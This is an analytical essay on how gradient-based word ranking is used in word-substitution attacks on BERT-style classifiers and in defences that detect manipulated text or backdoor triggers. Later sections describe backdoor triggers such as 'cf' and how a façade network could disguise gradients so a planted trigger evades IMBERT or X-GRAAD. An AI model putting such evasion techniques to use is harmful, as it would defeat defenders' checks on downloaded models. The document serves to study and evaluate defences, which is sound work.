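One response is to score influence and replaceability separately. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) takes a word's importance from the attention weights of a separate model, which needs no queries to the target, and then estimates how much a similar word could change the target's output. With white-box access, an attack could instead compute HotFlip's direction-aware estimate for each permitted synonym and rank words by their best result, although the estimate is often inaccurate for swaps. The 2020 benchmark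 tested only the gradient norm, so it doesn't show whether this method would match weighted saliency.

### Cheaper adversarial training

The time saved matters most when someone needs thousands of attacks, as in adversarial training, which adds successfully attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. Yoo and Qi, whose A2T attack produces such texts, timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier:

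| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler, deletion ranking | 17,268 |
| TextFooler, gradient ranking | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

Changing only TextFooler's ranking method halved its running time. A2T also checks similarity with a smaller model, which accounts for much of the additional time it saves. The comparison covers only time, so the faster version of TextFooler may have succeeded less often.

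The training method needs attacked versions of 20% of 20,000 IMDB reviews in each of three rounds, or 12,000 texts. At the measured speeds, generating them would take about 58 hours with the original TextFooler, 29 hours with gradient ranking and 20 hours with A2T. The actual processing times would be higher because failed attacks don't count towards the 20%, though running attacks on several processors at once would shorten the wait.

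The training made the classifiers more robust to A2T, whose success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI. Protection against other attacks was less consistent. Yoo and Qi tested two models on four datasets against four attacks not used in training, and success rates fell in 30 of the 32 combinations. Some reductions were large, such as TextFooler's fall from 85.0% to 66.0% against BERT on IMDB, but many were tiny, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. Accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews increased slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%.

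Yoo and Qi did not train an otherwise identical classifier on texts from a deletion-ranked attack, so their results don't show whether gradient ranking makes the classifier less robust. Any loss is probably small, because adversarial training needs many texts that fool the model, and an attack that misses some can find others. Attacking more than 20% of the training data also didn't make the IMDB classifier more robust.

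Yoo and Qi's experiments also show that the source of replacements matters. A variant called A2T-MLM keeps the gradient ranking and the similarity check but takes its replacements from BERT's predictions. Against ordinary BERT classifiers, this change raised the success rate from 42.9% to 76.6% on IMDB and from 20.9% to 37.7% on MR. The gain on IMDB is larger than any gap between two orders in the 2020 benchmark. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the extra successes are false, because a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning.

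### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use gradient-ranked attacks without isolating the effect of the ranking, so the 2020 benchmark still seems to be the best direct comparison. *WADBERT* (2026), for example, tests a classifier that detects attacks on websites. The classifier held up reasonably well against four attacks that don't use gradients, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but poorly against A2T-MLM, which ranks words by gradient. The ranking may be the reason, as the paper suggests, but the attacks also differ in their replacements and similarity checks. An altered web request may also no longer be valid, or no longer be an attack.

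Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking BERT*, ranked the words of tweets by gradient and replaced them with synonyms from an online dictionary service. They succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, changing about two words in each. They counted an attack as successful if the label changed or the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell below 0.5. They didn't compare the gradient ranking with any other, so its contribution to the success rate is unknown. Some successes are also doubtful. One changes "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality", and a classifier that scores this as less negative is arguably correct.

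Other recent work compares rankings that need only the model's outputs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) measures attack success and the number of queries for different ways of selecting words, using WordNet synonyms and 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) chose between LIME and mask scores for 15 combinations of task and model. They chose LIME for only three, although it used many more queries. They based each choice on 10 to 50 texts and changed other settings at the same time, so their results are weak evidence about the rankings.

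Their attack changed the label in 97% of cases, but human judges who rated a sample of the altered texts found that only 7% kept their original meaning. The sample came from the fact-checking task, and almost all of it came from attacks on an adversarially trained model, which probably required more drastic changes. In one altered text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

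## Use in detecting and defusing manipulated text

The attacks in the previous section change words that influence the label, so a defender can use the same kind of ranking to look for the changed words. If changing a word flipped the label, the new label should depend heavily on the changed word, and the gradient for that word should be large. The defender would then need to mask or inspect only the top-ranked words.

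This reasoning can fail because the attacker ranks the words of the original text, while the defender sees only the altered one, where the replacement word has a different embedding and gradient. A large gradient also isn't suspicious in itself, since every text has a top-ranked word. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a sometimes tedious film", in which "tedious" decides the label although nobody has tampered with it. Most gradient-based defences therefore use the ranking to choose words and then apply a second test to them.

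### Masking the top-ranked words

GradMask (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) masks the words with the largest gradients and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its label changes. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that attacks often push a text only just past the boundary between two labels, so masking the altered words should change the confidence more than masking words in an ordinary text.

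Zhang and colleagues tested GradMask on sets of texts that were half ordinary and half manipulated, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The PWWS and TextFooler attacks replace words, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug mainly alter characters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Texts, classifier | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 95.3 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
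| AG News, convolutional | 80.6 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.3 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 87.0 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 79.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GradMask does better on BERT because BERT is usually very confident in its labels, which leaves more room for masking to lower the confidence. The convolutional network gives more moderate probabilities, so the change is harder to see.

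Masking can also help restore the correct label. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with random noise in some hidden layers and with the top-ranked tokens masked. To classify a new text, their program masks tokens with large gradients, runs the noisy model several times and takes a vote. If the vote isn't clear enough, it makes more copies of the text, masks a different random selection of the top-ranked tokens in each, and combines the predictions.

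The next table shows the percentage of texts that BERT and RoBERTa classified correctly under attack, averaged over the TextFooler, PWWS and BAE attacks. The middle column gives results for the same method without masks at prediction time.

| Texts, classifier | Ordinary training | Noise without masks | Noise and masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 11.3 | 50.1 | 65.1 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 8.1 | 51.0 | 77.5 |
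| AG News, BERT | 43.9 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 51.1 | 76.1 | 81.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within two points of the normally trained models'. The masks helped in every case but added only 4 to 5 points on news and 15 to 26 on film reviews, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

To test whether choosing words by gradient worked better than choosing them at random, Moon and colleagues removed the noise and the random choice of masks from their model and compared this simpler version with a model trained on randomly masked texts. With two masks per text, attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time against gradient-guided masking. Against random masking, they succeeded 96.3% of the time when the model averaged its predictions over 50 masked copies, but 76.6% when it used a single copy.

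Moon and colleagues argue that the single-copy result is misleading because random masks change the classifier's output from one query to the next, which disrupts the attack's search without making the classifier more robust. Gradient-guided masking beat the 50-copy version by 1 to 16 points for every number of masks from one to five, which is some evidence that the gradient helps. But attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time in all five cases, so masking the top words is weak protection by itself.

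The objection about confused attacks also applies to the full method, because it uses random noise and sometimes random masks. In one test against TextFooler, removing the second round of random masks lowered accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 64%. The researchers averaged the model's scores instead of counting votes so that attacks could still detect small changes in confidence. An attacker who averages over repeated queries might still succeed more often than these figures indicate.

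### How much the gradient helps to skip words

To save time, GradMLMD ranks words by gradient and tries a language model's replacements for only the top 30%. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version that masks every word, on three datasets with four classifiers and four attacks. They measured F1, which combines the share of manipulated texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

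GradMLMD detects manipulated text almost as well when it skips most of the words. In 43 of the 48 combinations, F1 either rose or fell by no more than 0.5%. One of the larger drops was 1.1%, for a recurrent network on news. With BERT on AG News, F1 against TextFooler was 0.981 when GradMLMD tested 30% of the words and 0.985 when it tested all of them.

The gradient's contribution is less clear. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the words that would be skipped based on the gradient had also proved unneeded in the full procedure. Across 12 combinations of dataset and attack on BERT, the average overlap was 0.86, which they take as proof that the gradient is effective.

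However, at least 70% of the words in every combination were unneeded. Skipping words at random would give an expected overlap equal to the share of unneeded words, which is 0.70 or more. An overlap of 0.86 could therefore be much better than chance or hardly better, depending on the true share. The table shows the calculation for a text of 100 words. GradMLMD skips 70 of them, and at an overlap of 0.86 the detector needs about 10 of the skipped words.

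| Unneeded words | Needed words | Needed words kept by gradient | Needed words kept by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 85 | 15 | 5 | 4.5 |

The gradient keeps more than twice as many useful words as chance in the first row, but is barely better than chance in the last. The lowest share in the 12 combinations is 70%, so the average must be higher, and the first row is probably too favourable to the gradient.

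Another of their experiments indirectly supports using the gradient to choose words. With BERT on AG News, they varied the share of words that the detector masked from 10% to 100%. They averaged the results over five runs, which suggests that they chose the words at random. F1 rose clearly until the detector masked about half the words and only slightly after that. With the gradient, masking 30% was enough, so it probably picks better words than chance, but a direct comparison with masking a random 30% would be much more convincing.

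The language model's replacements seem to matter more than how the detector selects and masks words. When Zhang and colleagues left out the replacements and checked only whether a mask changed the label, average accuracy on BERT fell from 95.2% to 91.5% across two datasets and four attacks. GradMask, which masks several words together, averaged 91.8% on the same tests.

### Whether altered words rank high

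Tuck and Verma tested the premise more directly, because they knew which words each attack had changed. Their 18 settings combined two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), three datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp) and three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug). Every manipulated text in their data had changed the classifier's label.

On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the 20 words ranked highest by gradient included more than 80% of the altered words. Zhu and colleagues give a median length of 152 words for Yelp reviews, so 20 words picked at random from a review of that length would include only about 13% of the altered words. This is strong evidence that altered words tend to have large gradients.

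Some of the success may come from GPS summing the norms of a word's pieces, which favours misspelled words and unusual synonyms. Repeating the test with the mean or maximum of the norms would show how much this matters.

Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing the 20 words that GPS masks before its trained detector judges the text. Attention rollout follows attention weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Masking a word moves the model's representation, and the last column gives the distance it moved in manipulated texts divided by the distance it moved in ordinary ones.

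| Ranking | Accuracy on AG News, RoBERTa, TextFooler | Average accuracy, 18 settings | Rise in masking sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm | 0.887 | 0.885 | 1.93 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.843 | 0.846 | 1.84 |
| attention rollout | 0.796 | 0.791 | 1.91 |
| random | 0.775 | 0.775 | 1.88 |

Choosing words by gradient beat choosing them at random in all 18 settings, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Yet masking sensitivity rose almost as much for random words as for the top-ranked ones. Tuck and Verma conclude that manipulated texts are unstable no matter which words the detector masks. If so, the gradient's advantage can't come from a larger average shift when the top-ranked words are masked.

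One possible source is the pattern of shifts. The detector receives the position and size of each shift, so a few altered words among ordinary ones might produce a recognisable pattern even if the average shift is no higher. Another possible source, unrelated to word selection, is the gradient scores that GPS also passes to the detector. The size of these scores may indicate that the classifier is unsure, whereas the random version gives every selected word a score of 1.

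The comparison therefore changes two things at once, and the average gap of 11 points is an upper limit on the ranking's contribution only if the two effects are additive. One could separate the effects by choosing words with the gradient and then setting all their scores to 1, or by choosing words at random and keeping their gradient scores.

Tuck and Verma also checked whether rankings that put the altered words near the top led to better detection. The rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDB, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 24 results. The correlation also varied by attack. It was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

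Character-level attacks on IMDB may be easy to detect. Masking 20 random words gave an accuracy of 0.936 with RoBERTa and 0.929 with DeBERTa, so a better ranking could add little. The high correlations on the other datasets are also less informative than they look, because each covers only four ranking methods over six combinations of attack and model. If the gradient version does best for any reason, including the scores it passes to the detector, the correlation will tend to be high.

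More computation didn't improve the ranking. For RoBERTa on AG News texts attacked with TextFooler, integrated gradients with 100 steps took about 0.3 seconds per text and reached an accuracy of 0.823, compared with 0.887 for the plain gradient.

The detector can fail on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. After training on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, its F1 was 0.943 on other DeepWordBug texts but only 0.649 on texts from BERT-Attack, which substitutes words. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on DeepWordBug worked much better, with an F1 of 0.862. These results suggest including subtle word substitutions in the training data, since misspellings alone seem to be poor preparation.

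### Finding backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a planted shortcut, like the artificial words in the earlier tests, where gradient norms did very well on BERT. Gradient norms should therefore also do well on triggers, and He et al. found that they did.

The BadNet attack inserted one, three or five rare strings, such as "cf", into a text. The gradient norm identified 98.5% of these strings on SST-2, 97.5% on a dataset of offensive tweets and 94.2% on AG News. Attention weights from the last layer identified between 36% and 61%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie", the gradient norm identified 60% to 76% of its tokens and attention identified 60% to 69%.

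Although the triggers could be found, deleting the three top-ranked tokens from every SST-2 text only cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered texts that get the attacker's label) from 100% to 36.7%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary reviews by about 17 points, to 75.8%, because the defence deleted words like "tedious". The remaining success rate roughly matches the share of texts that had five triggers and so kept two of them, which was about a third.

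To protect ordinary texts, He and colleagues' defence, IMBERT, deletes a top-ranked token only if its gradient norm is below 1. This rule relies on the confidence effect described earlier. A triggered model assigns such a high probability to the attacker's label that all the gradients in the text are small. The trigger still has the largest gradient in its text, but that gradient is typically smaller than those of important words in ordinary texts.

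With this rule, accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews recovered to 91.4%, but the BadNet success rate rose to 60.4%. The success rate fell to 12.2% when He and colleagues gave the defence the exact number of triggers in each text, which a real defender wouldn't know. IMBERT also did almost nothing against an attack that uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, which still succeeded 94.1% of the time. Such a text may have no single word to delete.

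X-GRAAD combines gradients with attention to choose which tokens to alter. Das and colleagues tested it against three attacks that used short, rare triggers (BadNets, RIPPLES and LWS). The table shows the highest success rate (%) among the three attacks after the defence was applied.

| Classifier | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 2.7 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| ALBERT | 20.1 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
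| RoBERTa | 1.8 | 1.5 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 22.4 | 26.2 | 48.5 |

The BERT results are excellent, especially since attacks still succeeded about 82% to 100% of the time after the BERT models were retrained on clean data. BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts was between 91% and 95%. ALBERT lost more accuracy in two cases. It scored 81.5% on SST-2 with the LWS attack and 84.4% on IMDB with BadNets, compared with 92.4% and 93.7% under ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent, as measured by the language model GPT-2.

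Das and colleagues also give success rates before and after the defence for some further attacks on a BERT model for SST-2:

| Trigger | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", training labels left correct | 100 | 1.2 | 93 | 91.5 |
| "the silver quill" | 100 | 1.2 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| "a crimson echo" | 100 | 5.8 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| "james bond" | 83 | 2.2 | 92.4 | 91.4 |

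The phrases were a reasonable challenge because X-GRAAD rates a text by its single highest-scoring token. In the examples Das and colleagues examined, the model relied mainly on one word of each phrase, such as "crimson" or "bond", so altering that word was usually enough to defuse the phrase.

The X-GRAAD paper also tests the gradient and attention scores separately on AG News, with BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT under two attacks. The combined score gave the lowest attack success rate in all six cases. This supports using both signals in X-GRAAD, but it doesn't show that attention alone finds triggers well. IMBERT's results suggest that the gradient works better than attention for rare words on BERT.

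The attack success rates reported for IMBERT and X-GRAAD should not be compared directly. For a BadNet attack on BERT with SST-2, He et al. report a success rate of 72.3% after applying the ONION defense, while Das et al. report 14.2%. Details such as the number of triggers in a text evidently affect the results a lot.

### When the attacker supplies the model

All the defences above assume that the gradients accurately reflect the model's behaviour. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* how to change a model's gradients without affecting its predictions. They merged the layers of a target model with those of a second network, the façade, whose gradients overwhelm the original ones. For example, they could train the façade to produce large gradients only for stop words. The method distorted the results of several kinds of gradient-based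 analysis on text classification, natural language inference and question answering.

For example, suppose someone adds 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a classifier's score, where x is one number in a word's embedding. This changes the score by at most 0.001, which almost never affects the label. But the added term oscillates rapidly, so its slope can be as large as 10. That may be far larger than the original slope, in which case the added term can determine the ranking.

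This matters little to a company that trained its own classifier from a trusted base model, but a great deal for backdoors. Das and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download, so the attacker controls the gradients that X-GRAAD uses to look for the trigger. The attacks in their tests had not tried to disguise those gradients.

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, with a gradient norm of 10 for the trigger and 1 for each of the others. The trigger's norm is 6.9 times the average of 1.45. If a façade raises the norms of five stop words to 50, the average rises to 13.7 and the ratio falls to 0.73. The façade would also inflate the scores of the clean texts that the defender uses to set the threshold, so the trigger would be even less likely to exceed it. IMBERT would delete stop words instead of the trigger, or delete nothing because the stop words'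 gradients are too large.

Tuck and Verma suggest that a defender without access to the classifier's weights could take gradients from a substitute model. This might also help against misleading gradients when the attacker replaces words with synonyms, because a synonym that fools one model may also influence another. It wouldn't help much with a backdoor, because a clean substitute has never learned to link the trigger "cf" to a label and is unlikely to give it a large gradient.

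Deleting words one at a time is a better check than gradients. If a single trigger controls the label, removing it must change the output, whatever its gradient. If the text contains several copies of the trigger, deleting one may not change the output, as with other redundant words. The check also requires running the model once for every word. For a model from an unknown supplier, the extra computation seems well worth it, at least on a sample of texts whose labels look wrong.

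### A detector that needs no gradients

Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard finds suspicious words without using the classifier's gradients. It uses ELECTRA, a network trained to recognise which tokens in a text another model has replaced. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA unchanged to find the five tokens that look most like replacements. It then masks all five and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its original label changes by more than about 0.3. This takes two runs of the classifier and one of ELECTRA.

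They compared it with GradMask on a BERT classifier, using four word-substitution attacks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage of pairs of one manipulated and one ordinary text in which the manipulated text scores higher. TF-adj is a stricter version of TextFooler that produces more natural text.

| Texts, method | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
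| AG News, GradMask | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| AG News, RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| IMDB, GradMask | 96.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| IMDB, RTD-Guard | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| Yelp, GradMask | 97.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Yelp, RTD-Guard | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

RTD-Guard performed best in every comparison, though often by a small margin. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the gradient's weaker results. One is that the attacker ranks words by their importance to the correct label, while the defender has only the wrong label that the attack produced. This can't explain the results on IMDB and Yelp, which have two labels, because the choice of label in the loss then doesn't affect the order of the words. It could contribute on AG News, which has four labels and the largest gaps on average.

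Their other reason is more convincing. The gradient tends to select the altered words in a manipulated text, but in an ordinary text it selects the words that carry the meaning. Masking several of those can change the classifier's confidence as much as masking an attacker's words, which causes false alarms. GradMask worked best with one masked word for most attacks and two for TF-adj, and masking more lowered its F1. RTD-Guard masks the least natural words, which in an ordinary text are often names or rare terms, so it can usually mask five without changing the label. Deleting three words from every review lowers IMBERT's accuracy for the same reason that GradMask raises false alarms.

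RTD-Guard's reported speed advantage over GradMask is less persuasive. On 2,444 news texts, RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds and GradMask took 168.3, while running the classifier alone took 8.9. Ranking words by gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and checking the masked text adds a fourth, so GradMask should take about 36 seconds, almost the same as RTD-Guard. The extra time probably comes from how GradMask was implemented, for example if it processed texts one by one.

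Even RTD-Guard, the better detector, would produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. On AG News, it caught 97.5% of the texts manipulated by TextFooler at a setting that also flagged 10% of ordinary texts. If one text in a hundred were manipulated, 10,000 texts would produce about 98 correct alarms and 990 false ones. A service could use the alarms to select texts for a slower check, but it couldn't reasonably reject every flagged text.

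Searching for unnatural words can also miss fluent triggers that gradients can help find. In experiments by He and colleagues, an attack using the trigger sentence "I watched this movie" still succeeded 99.8% of the time against ONION because the sentence is fluent. IMBERT reduced the rate to 18.9% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on word substitutions, but ELECTRA probably wouldn't flag that sentence either. To guard against both kinds of manipulation, a defender could test the few least natural words and, separately, the few with the largest gradients.
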